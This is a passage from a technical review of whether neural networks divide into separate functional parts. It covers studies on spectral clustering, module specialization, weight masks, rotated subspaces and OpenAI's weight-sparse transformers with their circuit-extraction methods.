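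Shuffling does not remove the problem. Rescaling also changes the n-cuts of the shuffles, because each shuffle of the rescaled network keeps the weight of 10 in its first layer. The n-cuts of the real network and its shuffles need not change by the same factor, so a network's rank among its shuffles may depend on how its units are scaled.

Hod and colleagues make one correction to the weights, for batch normalization. Batch normalization subtracts the mean of a unit's incoming sum over many examples, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies the result by a learned factor γ and adds a learned constant. They multiply the weights by γ/√(σ² + ε), where ε is a small constant, so that the edges reflect the scaling the network applies. Multiplying all of a unit's incoming weights by 10 also multiplies σ by 10, so the corrected edges hardly change. Hod and colleagues use the plain absolute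 weights where two layers have no batch normalization between them, so the problem in the six-unit example remains there. Even with batch normalization, multiplying a unit's γ and learned constant by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the graph but not the function that a ReLU network computes.

Normalizing every unit before clustering can help. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) rescales the weights into each unit so that their squares add up to 1 before computing the Laplacian. In the six-unit example, this gives the original and the rescaled network the same n-cut, about 0.049, because each output receives input from only one hidden unit. If y₂ also received input from h₁, dividing h₂'s outgoing weight by 10 would change the balance between y₂'s two inputs, and normalizing y₂'s weights would not restore it.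 A complete correction would go through the layers in order and multiply each hidden unit's outgoing weights by the factor divided out of its incoming ones, so that all rescaled versions of a network would lead to the same graph.

The problem arises only when groups are partially separated. Rescaling multiplies weights by positive numbers, so it never creates or removes a connection. If two groups have no edges between them, their n-cut is 0 in every rescaled version of the network.

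## Whether separately wired parts do separate jobs

Spectral clustering can show that a network's weights fall into groups, but not whether the groups do different things. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman tested this by building small networks from two modules, choosing how many connections ran between the modules, and training the networks on a task with two known sub-tasks.

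### Two modules and an adjustable link

In the main experiment, each module is a recurrent network of 25 densely connected units and receives an image of one handwritten digit. Together, the modules have to give the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. For 4 and 8 the answer is 4, and for 4 and 7 it is 7. Neither module can solve this alone, but each needs only one bit from the other, indicating whether the other digit is odd or even. The obvious division of labour is for each module to recognise its own digit and pass on whether it is odd or even.

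Béna and Goodman vary p, the fraction of the 25 × 25 = 625 possible connections in each direction that exist. They measure structural modularity with Q, the share of connections that lie inside the modules minus the share expected by chance. For two equal modules, the chance share is one half. If each module has n² connections inside it and pn² leading to the other, the share inside is 1/(1 + p), so

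Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

| Connections in each direction | Share inside the modules | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 625 (all) | 50% | 0 |
| 110 | 85% | 0.35 |
| 69 | 90% | 0.40 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.498 |

The maximum Q for two equal modules is 0.5, and a Q of 0.4 normally counts as very modular. If all weights were equal, a Q of 0.4 would correspond to an n-cut of 0.2, compared with 1 for no separation.

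### Three measures of specialization

Béna and Goodman score how strongly a module is linked to a digit in three ways. For probing, they freeze the trained network and train a separate network to identify the digit from that module's activity alone. For ablation, they train a readout to identify the digits from both modules, then blank out one module and measure how much worse the readout identifies each digit. For correlation, they compare a module's activity across pairs of inputs that share one digit. If the activity stays similar when only the other digit changes, it depends mainly on the shared digit.

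They rescale each score so that 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. A module's specialization is its score for one digit minus its score for the other, and the network's is

F = |F₀ − F₁| / 2,

where F₀ and F₁ are the values for the two modules. For example, suppose a probe reads a module's own digit with 91% accuracy and the other digit with 55%. Chance is 10%, so the rescaled scores are (0.91 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.9 and (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.5, and the module's specialization is 0.4. If the other module is its mirror image, F is also 0.4.

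A probe can be misleading because it may learn to do the recognition itself. Béna and Goodman found in their 2021 preprint, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, that a retrained readout could identify the digits very well even from a module with random, untrained recurrent weights, because the module's activity still contained most of the image. They therefore passed the output through a bottleneck of five units and retrained only the step after it. The ablation measure in the 2025 paper also uses a newly trained readout, so it shows what information a module supplies but not how the original network uses it.

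### How much separation it takes

All three measures rose with structural modularity, but even above a Q of 0.4 the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum.

The 2021 preprint found a similar pattern with modules of 100 units and partly different measures. At a Q of 0.35, the networks showed little or no specialization. On two of the measures, specialization did not begin to rise until Q passed 0.49. On the third, which was based on weight masks, it rose from the start, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. Béna and Goodman concluded that a network can have moderately high structural modularity and almost no functional modularity.

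The number of connections left between modules helps explain this. At a Q of 0.4, modules of 25 units still have 69 connections in each direction, and modules of 100 units have about 1,100. A module needs only one bit to send whether its digit is odd or even, so these connections let it send far more about the digit than that. Q measures the proportion of connections that run between modules, but how much information can cross depends on their number. When each module had its own input and output, this number was the main factor in specialization.

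Without any connections between the modules, neither could depend on the other's image. But a single connection creates paths to every unit in the receiving module, because the unit it reaches feeds the others at the next time step. A connectivity matrix for several time steps would then show that nearly everything may depend on both images, even though specialization is at its strongest. In these networks, tracing paths understates how separate the modules are, while Q overstates it.

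### Scarce resources and the timing of communication

Béna and Goodman also varied the size of the modules and the relationship between the two digits. Fewer units and fewer connections both led to more specialization, though the size of the effect depended on the architecture. When both modules received both images, module size mattered most. The modules specialized once each was too small to recognize both digits alone. Larger modules could each recognize both, and nothing in the training discouraged this duplication.

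The modules did not specialise when the two digits were often the same, because recognising one digit then gives a good deal of information about the other. They specialised more when the inputs were letters, with a different set for each module.

The way the network produced its answer also affected measured specialization. In one design, each module had its own output, and the network used whichever output contained the largest value. Often one module ended up determining every answer while the other supplied context. The modules were then dividing the labour, but the module that determined the answer needed both digits, so the measures showed little specialization. A low score therefore shows only that the modules have not divided the work by digit.

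Specialization also changed while the network was running. When the images stayed the same and there were many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate, then stayed level. When Béna and Goodman added fresh noise to the images at every step, continued communication helped the modules, and specialization kept falling. In a third test, the digits appeared at random times. While only one digit was visible, both modules began to specialize in it. When the second appeared, each module turned to its own digit, and then the specialization faded. The wiring was the same throughout, so nobody could have told from it when the modules were specialized.

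These results show that separately wired parts of a network don't always have separate functions. They don't show how often such parts share functions in larger networks whose clusters form during training. The task is also unusual because it needs only one bit of communication, which Béna and Goodman suggest may be why specialization required such extreme sparsity in their 2021 experiments.

### Finding the weights that each job needs

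One can also start with a function and look for the weights that perform it. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) train a network on the whole task, freeze its weights, and then learn a mask for each sub-task. The mask multiplies each weight by 0 or 1, and they train it on the sub-task with a penalty for keeping weights. Every weight starts with a 90% chance of being kept, and by the end most of these probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The mask values have to be binary because fractional ones could rescale the weights and so create a new function.

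They mask weights instead of units because several computations can share a unit. Two jobs may use the same unit through different connections, and a method that groups whole units would put both jobs in one module.

In one experiment, a network received two two-digit numbers and an instruction to add or multiply them, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units. The masks for addition and multiplication shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, which suggests some separation by function. A single overlap percentage is hard to interpret because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used every weight that addition used, the shared weights would be only about 26% (1/3.8) of all the weights used.

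A feedforward network with the addition mask tended to add even when instructed to multiply. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network with gates that control its memory, tended to give invalid answers instead. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the two operations were more intertwined in the LSTM.

A second experiment tested whether networks reuse a function. The network had to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each pair. One adder could serve both sums if the network routed the numbers to it in turn. But the two masks shared few weights. The test also used the inverted mask for the first sum, which removes every weight that the mask keeps:

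| Accuracy | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, mask for first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward, inverted mask | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM, mask for first sum | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM, inverted mask | 2% | 100% |

The networks had apparently learned addition twice, in two well-separated parts. An analyst who grouped the weights would find both parts and might wrongly expect them to do different jobs. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They suggest that ordinary networks cannot easily convert data from different sources into a common form that one module could process.

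Capacity matters here too. In another test, a network learned a series of digit tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, so it needed only a new first layer for each task. It still used mostly new weights until it ran out of free ones, and only then shared weights between tasks. Spare capacity allowed duplication in both studies: both of Béna and Goodman's modules could recognise both digits, and Csordás and colleagues' network learned the same function several times.

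The method also found weights that mattered to only one class in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. A mask trained on nine of the ten classes removed weights used only for the missing class. Accuracy on that class fell sharply, while the others lost little. Without the weights for "airplane", the network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The output layer used a mask trained on all ten classes, so the drop in accuracy was not simply due to disconnecting the missing class's output.

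A successful mask shows that the remaining weights are sufficient for a sub-task, but not necessarily that the full network performs it in the same way. Béna and Goodman note that masks can find high-performing subnetworks even in networks with random weights. Their own masks did substantially better on trained networks, which suggests that the method also detects something learned in training. The inverted masks provide further evidence by showing what the rest of the network can do without the selected weights.

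### Networks trained to have separate clusters

Training a network to form separate clusters, a method Filan and colleagues introduced, might also separate its functions. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with four fixed clusters. They report the test in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, an earlier version of their paper on cross-cluster modularity. For each class, they repeatedly removed connections that did not contribute and measured the share of the model's parameters that remained in the circuit.

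For every class, the circuit was larger in an ordinary model than in the clustered one, by between 33% and 90%, averaging 61%. On MNIST the range was 8% to 68%. The smaller circuits give an analyst less to read, but they do not show that the clusters do different jobs. With four equal clusters, three quarters of the possible connections in a layer run between clusters, and training pushes these towards zero. Circuits could therefore shrink even if every class still used all four clusters. Two small circuits may also overlap, as class circuits do in some vision transformers.

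Golechha and colleagues tested specialization more directly by switching clusters off. They kept one cluster active and set the others to zero to see whether it was sufficient for a class, then switched off only that cluster to see whether it was necessary. One cluster was both sufficient and necessary for "deer", and another for "truck". A third was sufficient for "ship" and helped with "airplane" and "bird".

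They present this as evidence that the clusters specialise by class, but they show the test only for the clustered model. If an ordinary network were divided into four arbitrary blocks, some blocks might also matter more to some classes than others. Without that comparison, the result does not show that the training made the clusters more specialised. Accuracy on a single class can also mislead, because a network that answered "ship" for every image would be right about every ship. A stricter test would count the other images that the network wrongly called ships.

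For GPT-2 small, an early language model, the paper does include an ordinary model for comparison. Golechha and colleagues took predictions that the full model got right, kept only one of four clusters active at a time, and counted how many clusters failed. All four failed on about 30% of the predictions in the ordinary model but only about 1% in the clustered one. Predictions on which exactly one cluster failed were more common in the clustered model. The paper describes these as predictions that need only one cluster, but the other three clusters each got them right alone. This suggests that the clusters can stand in for one another on these predictions, which is closer to the duplicated adders than to specialization.

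### Functions spread across all the units

All these studies look for functions in particular units or weights. Béna and Goodman acknowledge that by measuring only the two modules they had built, they could miss specialised parts spread across both. They cite Hod and colleagues as evidence that functions can emerge even without modular structure.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for such parts in combinations of units. Suppose two units carry the values

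h₁ = a + b and h₂ = a − b,

where one task needs a and another needs b. Each unit carries both values, so switching off either one damages both tasks. But half the sum of the units is a, and half the difference is b. Setting the sum to zero while preserving the difference changes the activities to b and −b, which removes a and leaves b intact. The two functions are separate, but they lie along diagonal directions in the space of activities.

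Saha and colleagues search for such directions with a matrix Q (unrelated to the modularity score) that turns a layer's activities h into new coordinates z = Qh. They divide z into a block for each of two functions and a remainder. They use three kinds of matrix:

- A permutation only reorders the units, so the blocks are groups of units.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the space, as in the example, where the two directions are at right angles.
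- A general invertible matrix allows directions at other angles. If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, for example, h₁ − h₂ gives a and h₂ gives b, but no rotation separates both cleanly.

For recurrent networks, they train Q so that a simple readout can perform each task from its own block. They then test the blocks by ablation. At every time step they convert the activities to z, set one block to zero, convert back and let the network continue. They look for a double dissociation, a test from neuroscience in which damaging one part impairs only one function and damaging another part impairs only the other. Their score is

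DDI = max(min(S₁, S₂) − max(T₁, T₂), 0),

where S₁ and S₂ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the ablations target, and T₁ and T₂ are the drops on the tasks they should spare. If the targeted tasks lose 60 and 50 percentage points and the others lose 10 and 5, the score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The main test used networks of 256 units that had learned 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues compared networks whose activation function was softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, with networks that used tanh, an S-shaped function.

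| Parts | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotated directions | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear directions | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A more thorough search for groups of units raised the tanh score only to 0.08. Anyone who examined those units one group at a time would conclude that the network had no separate parts for the two tasks. With softplus, training did not find the best general linear map. These maps include all rotations, so the best one must do at least as well as the best rotation, but the one that training found did slightly worse.

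A flexible enough map might create a separation that the network does not have, and Saha and colleagues tested for this. For pairs of tasks that share computations, the best score was only about 0.05, even with general linear maps. In ten networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored about 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The separation therefore depends on the network as well as the map.

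The motion and colour networks also show why ablation is needed. A single direction explained 77% of the variance in motion strength, and another did almost as well for colour. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks could do the task without the directions from which the information was easiest to read.

The evidence from larger pretrained models is weaker. The paper's abstract describes separation under ablation in vision and language models, but the experiments on these models used retrieval. One test was whether an image's nearest neighbours in the "content" block showed the same scene and those in the "style" block had the same artistic style. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, an image's neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block. With groups of units, the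 ratio was only 1.1. These results show that content and style can be read separately, but not that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues propose testing behaviour next.

Like the method of Shi and colleagues, this one also needs to be told in advance which functions to look for.

### Separation that the wiring hides

The two-unit example also shows how a graph of a network can miss a real separation. Let the inputs be a and b, leave out the nonlinear function, and let the outputs be

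y₁ = ½h₁ + ½h₂ = a and y₂ = ½h₁ − ½h₂ = b.

Each output depends on only one input, but every possible connection exists and all the weights in a layer have the same absolute size. Every entry of the connectivity matrix is 1. Shuffling the absolute weights changes nothing, so the network is exactly as clusterable as its shuffled versions. The paths from b to y₁ cancel, but the graph doesn't include the signs of the weights, so it doesn't show the separation.

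A unit graph can therefore make functions look more separate than they are, or less. In the networks of Béna and Goodman, the few connections between modules carried enough information to mix their functions, so the functions were less separate than the graph suggested. Here the graph shows no separation, although the two functions are completely separate.

Sparsity might make the second error less common. A network that sends a through one unit and b through the other computes the same outputs with four weights instead of eight, and its graph shows two separate chains. Training that limits the number of weights would favour this version. Pruning the mixed version may not produce it, because deleting one weight breaks a cancellation. Without the connection from b to h₂, for example, y₁ becomes a + b/2 instead of a, and the network would need retraining to reach the separate version.

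## Small language models trained with few connections

Gao and colleagues tested whether limiting the number of weights during training makes language models easier to read. OpenAI released the work in November 2025, and the researchers presented it in 2026 at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

### Training under a limit

Most of Gao and colleagues' models have eight layers and take in up to 256 tokens at a time, where a token is a word, symbol or fragment of text. The models learned to predict the next token of Python programs that two versions of GPT-4 had written. The data combined 10 billion tokens of simple, repetitive code with 25 billion tokens of more varied code. The researchers hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits visible in small models.

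After each step, training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, so every matrix has the same fraction of nonzero weights. The optimizer still updates the weights at zero, so a missing connection can return if a single update makes its weight large enough to replace one of those kept. In the pruning loop of Han and colleagues, by contrast, deleted connections do not return.

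The limit on nonzero weights tightens over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. It also applies to biases and token embeddings. A milder limit on activations keeps only the largest quarter of the values wherever a block reads, computes or writes.

One component, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens (2,048 × 2,048), stays dense. It adds a score for each possible next token based only on the current one, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other. But like the direct connections that Germain and colleagues added to their networks, the table is a route that doesn't appear in the other weight matrices. It connects the current token directly to every output, however sparse the rest of the model is.

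### Nodes and edges in a transformer

For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel, and most of these models have 2,048 channels. The list starts as the token's embedding, the values the model has learned for that token. Two blocks in each layer then read from the channels and add their results back.

The MLP block is a small feedforward network that works on one token at a time, while the attention block moves information between tokens. The attention block computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values. Each attention block contains several units that do this, called heads. After the last layer, a matrix converts the channels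 into a score for each possible next token.

Gao and colleagues define a node as a neuron in an MLP, a channel of a query, key or value, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads from one residual channel and writes to another forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges. Activations in a residual channel carry over from one layer to the next without passing through any weight, so a path can skip any number of blocks.

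### Why a zero weight does not remove every influence

Before a block reads the residual stream, the model rescales it. The method is RMSNorm, which divides each of the n channels by the root mean square of all of them:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ / √((x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²) / n).

If the weight from channel 2 to a neuron is zero, the neuron doesn't read x̂₂. But if it reads x̂₁, channel 2 can still affect it through the denominator of x̂₁. When four channels have the values 2, 0, 0 and 0, the denominator is √(4/4) = 1, so x̂₁ is 2. If channel 2 rises from 0 to 2, the denominator becomes √(8/4) ≈ 1.41 and x̂₁ falls to 1.41.

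The proof that a missing path rules out dependence therefore doesn't apply here. A graph that included normalization would need an edge from every channel to every rescaled channel, so almost everything in the model would depend structurally on almost everything before it.

With many channels, the effect is usually small. If 2,048 channels all have a size of 1 and one of them doubles, the others shrink by 0.07%, but if it rises to 50, they shrink by a third. Normalization divides all channels by the same positive number, so it preserves their signs and the ratios between them. If a neuron reads only channels 1 and 3, channel 2 can therefore change the size of the sum the neuron receives before its bias is added, but not the sign. Gao and colleagues chose RMSNorm over the more common LayerNorm because LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the channels, so a channel at zero would not stay at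 zero.

Keeping only the largest quarter of the activations creates another link between them, because whether one is kept depends on the size of the others. The softmax in attention also creates links. In these models, if there is no path from an input to an output, no chain of weights carries an influence between them, but a claim of type (a), that the input cannot affect the output at all, needs further evidence.

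### Extracting a circuit for one task

Even the sparse models have too many connections to read as a whole, so Gao and colleagues took one task at a time and looked for the part of the model that performs it. They wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. In one, it must close a string with the kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string, which determines whether ".add" or "+=" comes next.

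The search for a circuit gives every node an adjustable number between −1 and 1. If the number is positive, the node works as usual. If not, the search holds the node's activation at its average over the pretraining data. Each node's setting is the same for all prompts and token positions.

An on-off switch is hard to train, because a small change in the number usually changes nothing, which leaves no slope to follow. The search therefore uses the real switch to compute the model's answers, but the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve to adjust the numbers. It minimises

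task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where the constant c sets the price of a node. Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task, each time with different settings. They then adjusted the number of nodes until the circuit reached a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer, since e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86. Guessing between the two options would give a loss of 0.69.

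At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Some of this difference arises because circuit size is measured by counting edges. If ten channels in a circuit feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them, even if most of them matter little, while a sparse model may have only a few. The ratio therefore reflects both how many nodes a task needs and how many connections each node has. The search for circuits also removes whole nodes, which puts dense models at a disadvantage if their functions lie in directions that combine many units, as in some of Saha and colleagues' networks.

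Each of Gao and colleagues' circuits is sufficient for its task by construction, because it reaches the target loss with every other node held at its average. To test whether each circuit is also necessary, they ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact. This severely damaged performance, even though the circuits contain a tiny fraction of the nodes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablation with averages is an imperfect test, and Drori's replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), presents evidence that the circuits can misrepresent the model's computation.

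### Closing a string

Small circuits are useful only if people can understand them. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits from two models by hand, spending about one working day on each. These examples show that people can understand some small circuits, but the three may not be typical, because the researchers chose tasks whose circuits looked simple.

The simplest circuit closes strings, and has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The model's vocabulary has one token for an opening parenthesis with a double quote and another for an opening parenthesis with a single quote. The circuit works in two steps:

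1. In the first MLP block, two neurons read the embedding of the opening token. One produces a positive value for either kind of quote and serves as a quote detector. The other produces a positive value for a double quote and a negative value for a single one, so it classifies the type.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the quote detector as its key and the type classifier as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type to the place where the string has to end.

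Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at 20 other tokens. The softmax then gives the opening quote e⁶/(e⁶ + 20) ≈ 95% of the attention. The head returns about 95% of the classifier's value at the opening quote. That value is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and the final matrix turns the head's output into a higher score for the matching closing quote.

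Gao and colleagues tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it on all the pretraining data, not just on the task. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant is a good approximation, though the variation it ignores has some use outside the task.

They also found that, on ordinary code, one node in the attention layer is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. They describe this example as hand-picked, and found that only some of the circuit's nodes keep exactly one meaning across the pretraining data.

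### Counting brackets

The second circuit determines whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. It does this by computing an average, whereas a person would count the brackets that are still open.

Each opening bracket writes to three residual channels, which an attention head combines into a single bracket detector. The head's query is close to zero, so the head gives every token about the same attention and returns the average of the detector over the text. This average measures nesting depth. A second head attends to the brackets only if the average is high enough, in which case it raises the score for two closing brackets.

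An average is an unreliable way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the model predicts two closing brackets when the average is above 0.08 and one otherwise. A nested list with two opening brackets among 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, so the model correctly predicts two. If the same list grows to 100 tokens, the average falls to 0.02 and the model would wrongly predict one. Gao and colleagues tested this in the full, unpruned model, and it did fail on long nested lists. The errors followed the strength of the channel that carries the average. They also caused the opposite error by placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, which made the model predict two closing brackets.

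The explanation predicted specific mistakes on inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, and the whole model made them. This is better evidence than the ablations for a claim of type (c), about what a part computes. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, possibly because they too average over the text. But long lists could be hard for other reasons, so the failure alone doesn't show that the two kinds of model share a mechanism.

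The published description is simpler than the circuit the search found. In that circuit, a later attention layer adds to the same depth channel much as the first head does. Gao and colleagues removed this contribution and scaled up the first head to compensate. To check that the two were redundant, they replaced the later layer's output with a linear function of the earlier one. The pretraining loss rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the output. They warn that such rescaling can hide a second function if used freely.

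The third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable called "current", is only partly understood. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program assigns it a value. A later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type.

### Reading a model without choosing a task

In all three cases, the researchers first chose a task and then found a circuit for it. Ideally, a reader could start from the model's connections and discover what it does, including behavior nobody thought to test. How feasible this is depends on how many connections lead away from a component.

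| Circuit | Main components | Edges to the rest of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing strings | 2 neurons, 1 query-key channel, 1 value channel | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 4 query-key channels, 3 value channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283 |

The string-closing circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges. A reader who found one of its neurons by chance would have 32 other connections to consider, which is manageable. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit without data from the task, but they expect the other two circuits to be much harder. The edge count for the bracket circuit also leaves out another 1,217 edges, which belong to 11 attention channels and 48 neurons that they dropped from the description.

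The unused edges also matter for a claim of type (b), that a reader can understand a part separately. Ablating everything outside the circuit leaves performance on the string task almost intact, so the other 32 edges make little difference there. But on other text they may carry signals into the same neurons, or send the neurons' output to parts of the model that do something else.

Interpreting a model's connections without choosing a task requires knowing what each connection does across all kinds of text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports an automated attempt at part of this. The researchers set one weight to zero, ran the model over a large body of text, and collected the positions where its predictions changed most. They gave these positions to a language model, which proposed 100 short Python rules for when the weight matters,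 such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

To score a rule, they kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the rule applied and measured what share r of the lost performance came back. They then restored the weight only where the rule did not apply and measured the share v that came back. The score is

s = min(r, 1 − v),

and a weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions. A rule that picked positions at random would fail, because restoring the weight at a fraction p of positions brings back about a fraction p of the performance. Its score would be about p, and so at most 0.5. For one weight in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues, the rule about "import" and "from" scored almost perfectly, with r at 100% and v at 0%.

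The study compared two sparse models with two dense ones. In the sparse models, 12% to 31% of nonzero weights passed on text that the language model had not seen when it wrote the rules. Under a stricter test, which required each score to stay reliably high across different samples of text, 15% and 9.6% of the weights passed in the two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the dense ones. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, an ICML 2026 abstract that appears to describe the same research, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones. The sparse models have higher percentages in both versions, but most of their nonzero weights still have no adequate description.

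The rate also depends on what a rule can express and which language model writes it. One weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best score for this weight was −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. Letting rules refer to tokens up to eight positions back raised the score to 0.83. Changing the language model that wrote the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

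A successful rule identifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Still, the rules can reveal detail that isn't visible in a neuron's activity. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues is active mostly on numbers, but some of its nine input weights matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. Another neuron, in Drori's sparse model of children's stories, looks like a detector for verbs of speech. Some of its weights respond to words like "said" and "whispered", but others reduce its activity on verbs of thinking, such as "believed".

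### What sparsity costs

For a model of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improves both, since there are more possible places for connections and each unit has fewer of them. Longer training improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger.

The main obstacle is computing time. Today's processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, so they handle scattered nonzero weights inefficiently. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in its hardware for dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion in its general-purpose circuits. Training also computes an update for every possible weight, even though it keeps only a few. For these reasons, sparse models need much more computation than dense ones of similar ability, and Gao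 and colleagues consider it infeasible to train the most capable models this way.

The method has limits besides computing time. OpenAI describes keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as an unsolved problem. On harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also do other things. Some nodes carry information in the size of their activation, so a reader has to explain how strongly they respond as well as when. OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of even these small models remain unexplained. It proposes looking for more efficient training methods or extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models.

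### Sparse circuits for dense models

Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at the second option with what they call bridges. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of translators before every attention and MLP block. One translator converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. The training objective rewards accurate translation. It also rewards hybrid models, which start with the layers of one model and switch to those of the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions.

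A bridge lets a researcher change one readable channel in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense one. For a string that began with a double quote, Gao and colleagues set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quote. When they used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, its probability of a single quote rose steeply. In a second test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions shifted in the expected direction, but less strongly.

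These results show that the dense model contains directions that correspond to the two channels and influence its output, but not that it computes the channels' values the same way the sparse model does. Gao and colleagues call the experiments preliminary, and they tested two tasks in a four-layer dense model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoid training a second model. They replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices,

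W ≈ AB,

which inserts a layer of intermediate units. Each unit reads from the inputs where its column of A is nonzero and writes to the outputs where its row of B is nonzero. For example, if ten inputs all feed the same ten outputs with equal weights, the original matrix has 100 connections. One intermediate unit can do the same with ten incoming connections and ten outgoing ones.

The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a sample of text, with a fixed limit on their total number of nonzero entries. Yan and colleagues then ranked the units by their estimated effect on a task and tested the highest-ranked ones by ablating either those units or all the others. They replaced one matrix at a time in models from GPT-2 Small to Qwen3.5-27B. At the same prediction loss, their circuits needed fewer edges than those from two methods that train a replacement for the matrix,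 and their method used less than 1% as much data.

They also compared their method with two exact factorizations of a GPT-2 matrix that have dense factors. The dense factorizations needed more edges for the same effect, so splitting a matrix into intermediate units isn't enough to produce small circuits. As in the comparison by Gao and colleagues, counting edges favours sparsity. Every unit in a dense factorization of this matrix has 3,840 edges, because it connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs.

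Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small. The small errors added up, and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the nonzero entries, without adding any new ones, reduced it to 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero entries, 26.8 million, reached 3.45. The replacement used 20.6 million tokens of text, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while the model trained from scratch used 2.9 billion.

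The model trained from scratch and the replacement had circuits of similar size on two of four tasks, comparing numbers and choosing the right pronoun. On the other two, removing the circuit from the model trained from scratch barely hurt its performance, and sometimes improved it, while the circuits in the replacement were still necessary. But about a third of the weights remained in this experiment, compared with one in 1,000 in the models of Gao and colleagues, so it doesn't show that factorization can replace very sparse training.

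A missing path in such a replacement also doesn't prove that the original model lacks one, because W still has its dense connections and the product AB only approximates them. Yan and colleagues note that a close match in average loss does not guarantee agreement on every input. The factorization isn't unique either, since a different sample of text, starting point or limit on nonzero entries can produce different units and therefore a different circuit for the same task.

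### Sparse activations as a test case

All these methods lack a known right answer to compare their results with, of the kind Patil and colleagues had for their logic functions. The language models built in *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) provide a partial substitute. Despite the name, these models have dense weights. Their activations are sparse because only the K most active neurons in each MLP block produce any output for a given token.

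Researchers trained 35 models with different widths and values of K on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each of the main model's five layers has 8,192 neurons, eight of which are active at a time. Because the output of a block is the sum of eight known contributions, researchers can check whether a method for finding features recovers them.

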